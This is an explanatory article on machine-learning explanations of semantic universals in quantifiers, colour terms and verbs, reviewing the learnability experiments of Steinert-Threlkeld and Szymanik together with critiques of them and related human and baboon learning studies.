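# Shane Steinert-Threlkeld's explanations of semantic universals with machine learning, and their critics

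## Semantic universals and two proposed explanations

A semantic universal is a property of meaning that all or nearly all languages share. Linguists have long collected universals of sound and grammar. Every language has consonants and vowels, for example, and most linguists hold that every language has nouns and verbs. Linguists began to study universals of meaning later, and to explain them later still. In a 2008 survey, Kai von Fintel and Lisa Matthewson judged the study of semantic universals "largely too immature to allow explorations of their sources".

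Why do the words of actual languages have so few kinds of meaning, when a word could in principle have any of an enormous number of meanings? English has "some" and "most" but no single word for "an even number of", and no other language seems to have one either.

Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Jakub Szymanik, a cognitive scientist at the University of Trento, have tried to answer this question with computer models. They began with words of quantity in *Learnability and semantic universals* (2019), because linguists had proposed more substantial semantic universals for these words than for any other kind. With various colleagues, they went on to study colour terms, verbs such as "know" and "believe", indefinite pronouns such as "someone", and modals such as "may" and "must". *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, a book manuscript from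 November 2026, is their fullest account of the work and offers two explanations, one based on learning and one on communication.

### Quantifiers and their properties

A determiner is a word such as "some", "every" or "most" that combines with a noun. In "Every student passed", the noun picks out a set A (the students) and the predicate picks out a set B (those who passed). The meaning of the determiner, its quantifier, is a relation between these two sets, and the sentence is true when the relation holds. Write A ∩ B for the members that A and B have in common, A \ B for the members of A outside B, and bars for the size of a set. Then:

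- "every" means A ⊆ B: all members of A are in B.
- "at most 3" means |A ∩ B| ≤ 3: no more than three members of A are in B.
- "most" means |A ∩ B| > |A \ B|: more members of A are inside B than outside it.

This treatment goes back to Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper, who in 1981 also proposed that all simple determiners are monotone. A quantifier is monotone if it always stays true when B grows (upward monotone) or always stays true when B shrinks (downward monotone). "Many" is upward monotone. If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work, since the bike riders include all the heavy-bike riders. "Few" is downward monotone. If few Amsterdammers ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy one.

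"An even number of" is neither upward nor downward monotone. Suppose that exactly two students passed, so that "An even number of students passed" is true. The sentence becomes false if a third student passes, which increases the overlap of A and B from 2 to 3, and also if one of the original two turns out to have failed, which reduces the overlap to 1. English speakers can express this meaning with a phrase, but Barwise and Cooper claim only that no language has a simple determiner for it. It is not entirely settled which words count as simple. A word that consists of a single morpheme (a smallest unit of meaning) certainly does, but some linguists argue that "most" has more than one, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik leave room for counting such words as simple.

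Another proposed universal is that simple determiners are quantitative, meaning that the truth of a sentence containing one depends only on the sizes of the sets, not on the order or identity of their members. "Most" is quantitative because it depends on only two numbers. "The first three" is not, because whether the first three people in a queue are tall can change when the same people line up in a different order. No language seems to have a one-word determiner with this meaning, and the 2019 paper invents the form "fthree" for it. Possessives such as "Susan's" are not quantitative either, because they depend on the identity of a particular person.

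The most widely discussed of the three properties is conservativity. A quantifier is conservative if its truth depends only on A and the part of B inside A. "Every student passed" amounts to "Every student is a student who passed", and people who are not students are irrelevant to both. The authors invent a non-conservative determiner, "equi", for contrast. "Equi students are at the park" means that there are as many students as there are people at the park. Checking this requires counting everyone at the park, students or not, and no known determiner works this way.

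Exact numerals are a difficult case for the monotonicity universal. "Exactly three" is not monotone, because it is true when the overlap is 3 but false when it is 2 or 4. If the plain word "three" means exactly three, then the universal as first stated is false. One response is that "three" means "at least three" and listeners infer the upper limit from context. Another is to weaken the universal by replacing monotonicity with a more general property, convexity. A meaning is convex if it contains every point between any two points it contains. For quantifiers, the points are situations, and a set lies between a smaller and a larger version of B if it contains the smaller one and is contained in the larger one. If the smaller and larger sets each contain exactly three students, any set between them must too, so "exactly three" is convex. "At least 6 or at most 2" is not convex, because it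 is true at 2 and at 6 but false at 4.

Every monotone quantifier is convex, and the convex quantifiers are those formed by joining an upward and a downward monotone quantifier with "and", as in "at least three and at most three". The 2026 manuscript therefore states the universal in a way that allows such conjunctions. Some simple words may even need this allowance for a range of several numbers. Dictionaries usually gloss the Polish numeral *kilka* as "between three and nine", though nobody appears to have tested whether the upper bound belongs to its meaning or comes from context. Convexity also has the advantage of applying well beyond quantifiers. For colours, it requires that if two shades count as green, every shade on the straight line between them does too.

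### When a universal has content

All these claims have the form "all words of kind K have meanings with property P", which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call a lexical property universal. Such a universal is weaker than the claim that some particular meaning, such as negation, has a word in every language. It is also easier to check, because deciding whether two words in different languages are both monotone is often not difficult, whereas deciding whether they mean exactly the same thing is notoriously so.

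The schema leaves two things to settle before anyone can test a universal. The first is what belongs to K. "Only Amsterdammers ride a bike to work" is a claim about people who are not Amsterdammers, so "only" is not conservative. If "only" is a determiner, it is a counterexample to the conservativity universal. The usual reply is that "only" is an adverb. There are independent grammatical grounds for this, but the manuscript concedes that with grammatical words in general, linguists risk using the same property both to decide which words belong to a category and to state what those words have in common.

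The other is the space of possible meanings. A universal has content only if it excludes some meanings that a word could have had. Edward Keenan and Jonathan Stavi gave the classic illustration in 1986. In a world with just two individuals, each can be in A only, in B only, in both or in neither, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible situations. A quantifier is true in some of these and false in the rest, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible quantifiers. For a conservative quantifier, it makes no difference whether an individual outside A is in B, so each individual has only three relevant states. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 situations to distinguish and 2⁹ = 512 quantifiers. Conservativity therefore excludes more than 99 percent of the full space. But some psychologists of language have proposed that the mind never represents B as a separate set and can only check the members of A one by one. If so, the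 512 conservative quantifiers are the only possible ones, and the universal excludes nothing.

### Two arguments from learning

Keenan and Stavi concluded from their count that a child who assumes determiners are conservative should find the right meaning sooner, because the child has 512 meanings to choose from instead of 65,536. On this view, a universal holds because it shrinks the set of hypotheses a learner has to consider. The reasoning resembles Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument, according to which children hear too little speech to work out a grammar unless innate constraints narrow the options. In *Unnatural Language Semantics*, Steinert-Threlkeld (2022) calls Keenan and Stavi's reasoning the "fencing-in" argument, since the learner never considers meanings that violate the universal.

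Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that a smaller space cannot be harder to search. One of their objections is that the gain may be negligible, and for this they rely on a simulation by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman from 2013. Piantadosi (2011), in *Learning and the language of thought*, describes an earlier version in detail. The simulated learner had to work out the meanings of eight English determiners, among them "the", "every", "most" and "neither", from utterances paired with small collections of coloured animals. Some of the utterances were false or inappropriate, to mimic the noise in real speech. The candidate meanings were 699 distinct functions that a small grammar of logical operations could generate. The learner weighed them by Bayes' rule:

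P(m | data) ∝ P(m) × P(u₁ | m, c₁) × P(u₂ | m, c₂) × …

Here m is a hypothesis about what the words mean, and each u is an utterance heard in a context c. The prior P(m) is higher for meanings with short formulas, and the remaining terms are higher for hypotheses that make the observed utterances likely.

Piantadosi then ran the simulation again with a learner who considered only conservative meanings, and it learned hardly any faster. Cutting the space of meanings by a factor of 128, as in the two-person world, provides only seven bits of information, and a modest number of utterances supplies more than that. Even a learner restricted to the handful of meanings that the eight words require did substantially better only on "a", "two" and "most". Most of the effort went into choosing between a few plausible meanings, so a restriction that doesn't rule those out helps little.

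It is less clear how far this result extends. The prior already made long and contrived meanings improbable, so a ban on non-conservative ones may have removed candidates that the learner was already unlikely to choose. The comparison also covered only conservativity, not the other universals. In *Learnability of Quantifiers*, a set of course slides, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) ask how sensitive the model is to its primitives and weights, and whether it bears on monotone quantifiers.

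Magri (2015), in *Universals on Natural Language Determiners from a PAC-learnability Perspective*, reports a result more favourable to the older argument. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class of meanings is learnable in this sense if some procedure will, with high probability, get any member of the class nearly right, whatever the distribution of examples, and if the number of examples required grows only polynomially with the number n of individuals. With the noun fixed, an unrestricted quantifier can be true of any selection from the 2ⁿ possible sets B. The number of examples required then grows exponentially, so the full class is not learnable. Restricting the class to monotone quantifiers does not make it learnable. Among the sets that contain exactly half of the individuals, none contains another, so a monotone quantifier can still be true of any selection of them,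 and the number of these sets also grows exponentially. The class does become learnable if it is restricted to quantifiers that are both conservative and indifferent to the identity of individuals, because with the noun fixed, only the size of the overlap between B and the noun's set matters, and this can take at most n + 1 values.

The two findings are compatible because they address different questions. Magri asks what a learner with no preferences among meanings could guarantee in the worst case, whereas the Bayesian simulation measures how well a learner that prefers short formulas learns eight real words. If children are more like the second learner, which seems likely, restricting the meanings they can consider matters less to them. Even under Magri's assumptions, the argument does not explain monotonicity.

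Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's other objection, which they regard as more fundamental, is that fencing-in can explain why there are universals at all but not why there are these particular ones. For example, the mirror image of conservativity is a rule that the truth of a quantifier depends only on B and on the part of A inside B. In the two-person world this rule also leaves exactly 512 candidates, so it would save a child just as much searching, yet determiners do not obey it. Magri's results weaken this objection somewhat by showing that some restrictions help far more than others, but they do not remove it, because swapping A and B turns one rule into the other, so both leave the same number of candidates.

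The newer argument, the ease-of-learning hypothesis, is that lexical property universals arise because meanings with the relevant property are easier to learn than meanings without it. Monotone quantifiers, for instance, should be easier to learn than "an even number of", which is not monotone. Earlier authors had hinted at this idea, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that nobody had fully worked it out for any semantic universal. Doing so requires an explicit model of learning in which the favoured meanings are in fact easier to learn, so they train neural networks. Unlike the argument from the size of the space of possible meanings, this hypothesis can account for particular universals, but it can also fail to, and conservativity has turned out to be the difficult case.

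The hypothesis also assumes that languages tend to have words for the meanings that are easier to learn and to express the harder ones with phrases. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call this plausible in the 2019 paper but do not test it. Ease of learning also does not determine which of the easy meanings get a word. For example, "not all" is monotone, quantitative and conservative, yet no language appears to have a simple determiner for it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that the hypothesis identifies candidates for words without predicting which of them languages will adopt. They allowed from the beginning that communicative needs might also play a part.

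Those needs are central to their efficient-communication hypothesis, according to which the languages whose words satisfy the universals are the ones that best balance complexity (how hard the language is to represent in the mind) against communicative cost (how badly, on average, a listener recovers what a speaker meant). No language can minimise both. A language with a single word for everything would be very simple but almost useless, while one with a separate word for every thought would be precise but have far too many words to remember.

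## Training neural networks to measure how hard a meaning is to learn

The most direct test of the ease-of-learning hypothesis is to teach people invented words. Several groups have done this, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik see two limits to the method. A participant usually gets only a few dozen examples, so it is hard to tell whether they have learned the meaning. Participants also speak a language that is already full of monotone determiners, and they may expect a new determiner to resemble those.

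A neural network is a program with many numerical settings, called weights, that change as it learns from examples. It starts with no language and can work through hundreds of thousands of examples. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) compares a network to a thermometer for meanings, in which the meanings it learns sooner are "warmer".

### The 2019 experiments

In their 2019 experiments, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik encoded each situation as a sequence of up to 20 objects. They represented each object with four numbers, a single 1 and three 0s. The position of the 1 shows whether the object is in both A and B, only in A, only in B or in neither. If A is the students and B is those who passed, a student who passed is 1 0 0 0 and a student who failed is 0 1 0 0. A few more numbers identify the word the network has to evaluate but, like an invented word such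 as "gleeb", give no hint of its meaning.

If the network had received only the number of objects in each group, a simpler input, it could not have learned "the first three", which depends on order. Without the objects outside A in its input, it could not have learned non-conservative meanings either.

The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running internal state. At each object it computes how much of the old state to erase and how much of the new input to store. After the last object it gives a probability that the sentence is true and a probability that it is false. The feedback is a number called the loss:

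loss = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and about 0.69 when it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. It grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. After every eight examples, an algorithm changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

"Every" is false in most random situations, so a network could score well on it by always answering "false". To prevent this, the authors used equal numbers of true and false examples for each quantifier. They trained on 70 percent of the examples and kept the rest for testing. They counted a quantifier as learned from the moment accuracy on the test examples rose above 95 percent and stayed there for the rest of the trial.

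Each network learned two quantifiers at once, one with the property in question and one without it. The monotonicity experiments compared "at least 4" (upward monotone) and "at most 3" (downward monotone) each with "at least 6 or at most 2", which is neither. Each comparison used 30 trials, with new random weights and examples every time, and measured the difference in learning time within each trial. The networks learned the monotone quantifier faster in both comparisons, and the difference was too consistent to be chance (t = −9.36, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for "at least 4"; t = −15.25, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for "at most 3").

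These p-values rule out luck with the starting weights, but they don't show that the three quantifiers are representative, because all 30 trials repeat the same comparison. The result also has a fairly plain explanation. A network needs one cut-off on the number of objects in both A and B to judge "at least 4", but two to judge "at least 6 or at most 2".

The design also limits what such experiments can show about convexity, the weaker property that would let "three" mean exactly three. "At least 6 or at most 2" is the negation of "between 3 and 5". With equal numbers of true and false examples and one output for each answer, learning a quantifier and learning its negation are the same task with the answers swapped. The network should therefore find the two equally hard, so its difficulty in learning them can't explain why languages would accept "between 3 and 5", which is convex, and reject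 its negation, which isn't. The original monotonicity universal doesn't have this problem, because the negation of a monotone quantifier is also monotone.

To test the claim that simple determiners are quantitative, the authors compared "at least 3" with "the first 3". One trial failed to reach the threshold for either quantifier, and in the other 29 the networks learned "at least 3" first (t = −7.55, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸). A reviewer pointed out that LSTMs tend to lose information from the beginning of a long sequence, which would make "the first 3" hard to learn for a reason unrelated to its meaning, so the authors reran the experiment with "the last 3". They lowered the threshold to 93 percent because many trials fell just short of 95 percent on "the last 3", and the gap was even more consistent (t = −26.45, p ≈ 7 × 10⁻²²).

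So forgetting the start of the sequence is not the whole explanation. But "the last 3" makes a different demand on memory, because a network can evaluate "the first 3" once it has seen three members of A, whereas for "the last 3" it has to keep updating its record of the latest three until the sequence ends. Both order-dependent meanings require keeping track of more than a simple count, at least for a learner that receives objects one by one.

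The same procedure gave conservative quantifiers no advantage.

### From pairs to a scale

To test more than hand-picked pairs of quantifiers, researchers need a way to score how monotone any quantifier is. *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning* (Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2021) uses a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much one can learn about a quantifier from a related monotone one.

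Take a quantifier Q, and let Q↑ be true in a situation whenever Q is true there or would be true with some smaller B. For "between 3 and 5", Q↑ is "at least 3", since any overlap of three or more can be cut down to between three and five. The degree is then

mon(Q) = I(Q; Q↑) / H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures the uncertainty about whether Q is true in a randomly chosen situation. I(Q; Q↑) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether Q↑ is true reduces that uncertainty. If Q is upward monotone, Q and Q↑ are the same, so knowing Q↑ removes all the uncertainty. "Some" therefore has degree 1.0. "Between 3 and 5" has degree 0.7517, because if "at least 3" is false, "between 3 and 5" must be false too, but if "at least 3" is true, the overlap could still be six or more. "An even number of" has degree 0.001, because almost every situation has a version with a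 smaller B in which the number is even, so knowing whether Q↑ is true reveals almost nothing about whether Q is.

A parallel measure for downward monotonicity uses larger versions of B, and both measures can also be applied to A. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note in the 2026 manuscript that studies may report any of these four scores, their mean or their maximum.

The score also depends on which situations one considers. If every way of dividing the objects among the four groups is equally likely, the formula gives "between 3 and 5" a degree of about 0.88 in situations with ten objects but only about 0.11 in situations with twenty, where overlaps of six or more are common. The values for "some" and "an even number of" hardly change. A quantifier's place in the middle of the scale therefore depends partly on the test situations, so a correlation between this degree and ease of learning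 is easiest to interpret at the two ends.

Christopher Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld tested for such a correlation in *Quantifiers That Are More Monotone Are Easier to Learn* (2025). They used a grammar of set operations, comparisons and logical connectives to generate a wide range of quantifiers, most of which no language has a word for. They measured difficulty by the area under a network's loss curve over a fixed amount of training, rather than by how long the network took to pass a threshold. The area is small if the loss falls quickly, and the measure works even for meanings that a network never masters. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, the less monotone quantifiers were clearly harder to learn. Convex quantifiers that were not monotone were harder than monotone ones but easier than other, less monotone quantifiers.

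In *The Unnatural Language ToolKit (ULTK)*, Imel, Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) replicated one of these results with an open-source software library. They generated 2,000 quantifiers and counted the training steps that networks needed to judge each one correctly. The networks typically learned monotone quantifiers much faster.

This sample is much better evidence than the 2019 pairs, because nobody picked the quantifiers one at a time. But it has its own bias, because a grammar produces meanings that have reasonably short formulas in that grammar, and these are a tiny and orderly part of all possible quantifiers. The evidence also doesn't show whether the networks respond to monotonicity itself or to something correlated with it, such as simplicity.

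### Colours and verbs

If ease of learning explains universals in general, it should also work for words that have nothing to do with quantity. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik turned to colour terms in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals* (2020). They used a standard three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look to people. They divided this space into seven categories in many different ways and gave each category a degree of convexity:

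degree = size of the category / size of its convex hull

The convex hull of a category is the smallest convex region that contains it. A category that fills its hull scores 1, and one shaped like a star scores less, because its hull includes the gaps between the star's points. The score for a colour system is a weighted average of the scores of its seven categories.

The authors then trained networks to assign single colours to categories and measured accuracy on unseen colours after a fixed amount of training. Accuracy was higher for more convex systems, and convexity predicted accuracy better than the other geometrical properties they measured. The result also held when they controlled for linear separability (whether flat boundaries can divide the categories). This control matters because the networks' boundaries are made of flat pieces, and the networks might favour convex regions for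 that reason alone.

Unlike the quantifier experiments, this one does not treat a category and its opposite alike, because the network chooses among seven labels rather than between "true" and "false". However, the input already places colours that look similar to people close together, so a network that generalises from each point to its neighbours will do well with compact regions. The study supports the idea that convex colour terms suit learners who perceive colour as people do, but not the stronger idea that convex categories are easier for any learner.

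Steinert-Threlkeld's *An Explanation of the Veridical Uniformity Universal* (2020) concerns verbs such as "know" that can take either a statement ("knows that Ann won") or a question ("knows who won"). A verb is veridical with statements if "She Vs that Ann won" implies that Ann won. It is veridical with questions if, when Ann won, "She Vs who won" implies "She Vs that Ann won". "Know" is veridical with both, and "be certain" with neither. The proposed universal is that every such verb is veridical with both or with neither.

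Steinert-Threlkeld invented two verbs that break the rule. "Knopinion" means "know" with a question but "have an opinion" with a statement, so it is veridical only with questions. "Wondows" means "be uncertain" with a question but "know" with a statement, so it is veridical only with statements. As Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe the results, networks were more accurate on "know" and "be certain" than on the invented verbs after the same amount of training. They describe no difference between "know" and "be certain", or between the two invented verbs.

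This study tests only four verbs, so it is closer in scale to the 2019 pairs than to the colour study. Each invented verb also combines two different attitudes, which might make it harder for a network to learn regardless of its veridicality. Comparing these verbs with mixed verbs that obey the universal would help to separate the effect of mixing from the effect of veridicality.

### From one learner to a language

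Even if every learner finds monotone meanings easier to learn, languages will not necessarily have words for them. Carcassi and colleagues addressed this gap in the argument with iterated learning, a simulation in which each generation learns from the output of the previous one.

Their model has 300 generations of ten networks each. The first generation starts with random quantifiers, which are very unlikely to have a high degree of monotonicity. Each network judges a limited number of situations true or false, and one or more networks in the next generation train on its judgments. Those networks then provide the judgments that train the following generation.

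The outcome depends on how many situations each parent passes on and how many times the child goes through them. A child that received every situation and trained until it matched every judgment would copy its parent exactly, so a random quantifier would survive unchanged. With fewer examples or less training, the child fills in what it missed according to its own biases. Small changes in the same direction then add up. In many of the settings tested, the degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1, but monotone quantifiers evolved consistently only in some of them.

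The model therefore supports the claim that a modest bias in individual learners can turn into a near-universal if transmission is imperfect in the right way. Children learn words from limited evidence, but the model does not determine which of its settings matches their situation. It also describes how the meaning of an existing word might drift, which is a little different from how a language comes to have a word for one meaning and a phrase for another. And since the networks never use the word to communicate, a quantifier does not have to be useful to survive in the model.

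### Does the result depend on the network?

Training a neural network is of little use for measuring how hard meanings are to learn if different meanings are harder for other learners. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose an "ease-of-learning invariance thesis". It holds that all sufficiently general learners find the same meanings easier and the same ones harder, though some meanings may take one learner far longer than another, and that semantic universals follow this shared order.

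The authors model the thesis on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. But the invariance of ease of learning is only a conjecture. Even under the theorem, changing the language can reverse which of two strings is more complex if their complexities are close. If learning works the same way, only meanings that differ greatly in difficulty are sure to keep their order.

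The evidence for the thesis is that the order of quantifiers from easiest to hardest to learn is largely the same for LSTMs and Transformers. A Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes all the items together and computes how much each one should influence the others, whereas an LSTM passes a running state from one item to the next. The agreement makes it unlikely that the order comes from the LSTM's form of memory.

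The agreement between the two networks shows less about learners in general, because they differ in architecture and share nearly everything else. In the experiment by Imel and colleagues, both had to judge the truth of quantifiers from the same grammar. Both also learn by gradually adjusting their weights to reduce an error. If the advantage for monotone quantifiers comes from the task, the encoding or this style of learning, both networks would show it. The encoding can matter, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest that the null result for conservativity may be partly due to an encoding that treats A and B symmetrically. A harder test would change these shared features by using, for example, pictures instead of labelled objects, only true sentences, or a learner that searches through explicit rules.

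Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik concede that the thesis is false without restrictions, because of the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. According to these theorems, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible pattern, so a learner that does well on some patterns must do badly on others. For any learner that favours monotone quantifiers, there is a possible learner with the opposite preference. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore limit the thesis to cognitively plausible, general-purpose learners and to "sufficiently natural" spaces of meanings, and call working out these limits the central problem of the programme.

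The limits must be set independently of the results. If a learner counts as "sufficiently general" only when it agrees with LSTMs, the thesis is true by definition. The restriction on meanings also needs care. At one point the authors bet that learners will agree about the meanings that human languages actually use. But explaining a universal requires comparing those meanings with ones that languages do not use, such as "an even number of", so the shared order of difficulty has to cover both.

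The networks may only approximate the meanings rather than learn them, a problem that Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir raised in 2024 in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length*. They studied formal languages rather than quantifiers, and their main example was a language in which each string is a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They had a set of weights with which an LSTM represents this rule perfectly. Under the usual training objectives, however, other weights that got the rule slightly wrong scored better, even with standard techniques that should favour simple solutions. The perfect solution became an optimum when they used an objective that adds the length of a description of the network to the length of a description of the data given the network.

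Matan Abudy and Orr Well, with the same three researchers, extended this work in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025). They started networks at perfect solutions and found that ordinary training moved them away, whereas under the description-length objective the perfect solutions still scored better than the approximations. *Cognitive Thermometers* compares architectures but not training objectives.

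This criticism affects what "easy to learn" means in the quantifier experiments. A network that is right 95 percent of the time about situations with at most 20 objects may not have learned a rule that works for 100. Some meanings are also much easier to approximate than others. A rough count is enough to judge "at least 4" in most situations, and errors occur mainly around three and four. With "an even number of", miscounting by one always gives the wrong answer. Part of the advantage of monotone quantifiers may therefore be that they are easier to approximate.

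That could still help to explain the universal, if children also begin with rough approximations. But people who know what "at least four" means can apply it to a crowd of any size, and the experiments don't show that the networks can. Testing the networks on situations much larger than any in training would show how much the measured order reflects the meanings themselves. Repeating the training with a description-length objective would show whether the order stays the same when the exact rule is also the best solution.

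## Human learners, and simplicity as a rival explanation

Experiments on neural networks can help explain semantic universals only if people find the same meanings hard to learn. Adults' knowledge of their own language can distort the comparison between people and networks. Young children know less language and animals know none, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that experiments on them are even smaller than those on adults. The two researchers still regard human experiments as essential for checking whether a difference found in networks also exists in people.

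### Teaching people and baboons new meanings

In *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) tested all three universals about determiners on adults. Szymanik, who co-authored the hypothesis, is also an author of this study, its broadest test on people.

The researchers recruited 395 native English speakers online and kept the 372 who made no mistakes in an easy attention check. Each participant learned one of eight meanings for the invented word "gleeb", with 44 to 50 people per meaning. On each trial they saw a sentence such as "Gleeb of the triangles are red" above a row of one to eight shapes and judged whether it was true. They received feedback on the first 84 trials but not on the last 12, which served as the test. The researchers counted anyone who answered at least 10 of the 12 test trials correctly as performing above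 chance.

| Meaning of "gleeb" | Universal it breaks | Mean accuracy | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | none | 81% | 51% |
| at most 2 | none | 67% | 30% |
| between 3 and 6 | monotonicity (but convex) | 67% | 22% |
| an even number of | monotonicity and convexity | 58% | 22% |
| the first 3 | quantity | 70% | 24% |
| the last 3 | quantity | 70% | 23% |
| not all | none | 67% | 43% |
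| not only | conservativity | 53% | 4% |

Participants were significantly more accurate on "at least 3" than on the other three number meanings and the two that depend on order, and more accurate on "not all" than on "not only". But the results for monotonicity and quantity both depend on "at least 3", which was unusually easy. "At most 2" also satisfies all three universals, yet participants learned it no better than "between 3 and 6", and their average accuracy on it was slightly lower than on "the first 3". Ramotowska and colleagues suggest that some participants understood "at most 2" but made mistakes when no shape had the named colour. On those displays, accuracy was 50 percent for "at most 2" and "an even number of", compared with 87 percent for "at least 3" and "between 3 and 6".

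The network experiments could not have revealed this difference, because "at most 2" is the negation of "at least 3", which makes the two equally hard for a network trained on equal numbers of true and false examples. The participants also saw equal numbers of each, but their accuracy on the two meanings differed by 14 percentage points. Some factor that the networks lack makes one meaning harder for people, perhaps the empty displays or a general difficulty with downward monotone words.

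Participants may also have relied on their knowledge of English. When they typed what they thought "gleeb" meant, many gave a familiar word such as "most", "some" or "half". Ramotowska and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for whether a participant had named the right determiner, a wrong one or none. The effect of conservativity remained significant, but the effect of quantity did not. "At least 3" was still easier than "at most 2" and "an even number of", but no longer significantly easier than "between 3 and 6". "Between 3 and 6" was now easier than "an even number of", which is the study's only evidence for an effect of convexity.

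This control is hard to interpret because whether people work out the right meaning depends partly on how easy that meaning is to learn, so controlling for this may remove some of the effect under study. The control also doesn't rule out help from English. The researchers chose displays on which no familiar word would give a perfect score, but a wrong guess can still produce many correct answers. Someone who thinks that "gleeb" means "most" will often be right if it means "at least 3", because both tend to be true when many shapes have the named colour. The same guess helps little if "gleeb" means "an even number of". So even among people who guessed wrong, some meanings may have an advantage because of words they already knew.

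Other experiments give somewhat better evidence for convexity. In 2019, Emmanuel Chemla, Brian Buccola and Isabelle Dautriche showed adults five coloured circles at a time and had them work out a hidden rule from feedback. The adults learned a rule with a gap (1, 2 or 4 red circles) more slowly than a monotone one (3, 4 or 5). Ramotowska and colleagues report no significant difference between the monotone rule and one that was only convex (2, 3 or 4). In a related experiment with Joël Fagot, the same researchers found that baboons learned monotone and convex rules more easily than rules with a gap, which suggests that a preference for convexity doesn't require language. The baboons found monotone and convex rules equally easy, so the experiment doesn't support a separate preference for monotonicity.

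### Conservativity

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's networks learned "not only", which is not conservative, as quickly as "not all", which is. Their encoding makes this result likely. "Not all students passed" is true if at least one student didn't pass, and the network receives such a student as 0 1 0 0. "Not only students passed" is true if at least one non-student passed, which the network receives as 0 0 1 0. The network therefore only has to detect a 1 in the second position for "not all" and in the third for "not only". Its weights start at random, so neither position has an advantage.

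Their other pair has the same symmetry, since both quantifiers compare the sizes of two of the four regions. "Most" compares A ∩ B with A \ B. They paired it with an invented quantifier that is true when A is larger than B. Because A ∩ B is part of both sets, this amounts to comparing A \ B with B \ A.

Children, unlike these networks, already know many determiners, all of them conservative. Mhasawade, Szabó and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity*, asked whether such experience could create a bias toward conservativity. They followed an early version of Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's experiment and trained an LSTM on six quantifiers at a time. Four had 6,000 training examples each, while the conservative "all" and the non-conservative "only" had 750 each. Over five experiments, they changed the four frequent quantifiers step by step from all conservative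 to all non-conservative. None of the mixtures produced such a bias. Average final accuracy was 91.17 percent for "all" and 91.16 percent for "only", and the two did not differ significantly at any point the researchers checked.

Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that children's bias does not come only from hearing mostly conservative words. This follows only if children generalise from familiar determiners no more than the network did. The network's input was symmetric, as in the original experiment, so it did not show which set came from the noun and which from the predicate. A child who can tell them apart might learn something the network could not from the same experience.

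Results from human learners conflict. Hunter and Lidz, in *Conservativity and learnability of determiners* (2013), taught "gleeb" to twenty children aged four and five, using a puppet that liked some picture cards "because gleeb girls are on the beach" and disliked others. After five training cards, the children sorted five new ones. Those learning "not all" sorted 4.1 correctly on average, while those learning "not only" averaged 3.1, which was not significantly better than chance.

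Spenader and de Villiers, in *Are conservative quantifiers easier to learn?* (2019), repeated the experiment with 18 adults and about 20 children and found no significant difference, though both groups scored slightly higher on "not only". The adults who sorted every card correctly for "not only" said they had noticed that the puppet liked any card with boys on the beach. They could ignore the sentence, so a perfect score did not show that they had learned a determiner.

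Spenader and de Villiers then tried a different method, in which a puppet corrected false sentences by giving toy figures treasure chests or taking them away. Dutch children learned an invented word almost perfectly when it meant "all" or "only", but just five of 18 learned it when it meant "not all", and four of 19 when it meant "not only".

With so few people per meaning, these studies could easily miss a real difference or find a spurious one. Larger experiments on adults, such as the 2026 one, favour conservative meanings. Ramotowska and colleagues also describe four experiments from *New evidence for the unlearnability of non-conservative quantifiers* (Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou, 2022), in which adults scored below chance on non-conservative determiners even after being told what the new word meant.

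Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou (2024), in *The strength of a universal*, tested a weaker version of the universal, which allows a determiner to depend on its first set or its second, but not both. They found that adults could learn conservative determiners but not ones that satisfy only the weaker version. People therefore seem to treat the noun and the predicate differently, which the networks' encoding does not allow for.

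Part of the difficulty may come from the sentence rather than the meaning. Ramotowska and colleagues used the frame "gleeb of the triangles" to make participants treat "gleeb" as a determiner. English allows "most of the triangles" but not "only of the triangles", so participants may never have considered a meaning like "not only". In 2022, Ramotowska reported a similar experiment without "of the" that found no difference between "not all" and "not only". An experiment that varied only the frame would be stronger evidence than this comparison between two studies.

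Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that conservativity may not be a property of word meanings. On accounts by Danny Fox, Jacopo Romoli and others, it follows from how grammar builds sentences. Roughly, in "every student passed", the phrase "every student" moves to the front of the sentence's underlying structure and leaves a copy behind, so the predicate comes to mean "is a student who passed". The determiner then relates A to A ∩ B, not to all of B.

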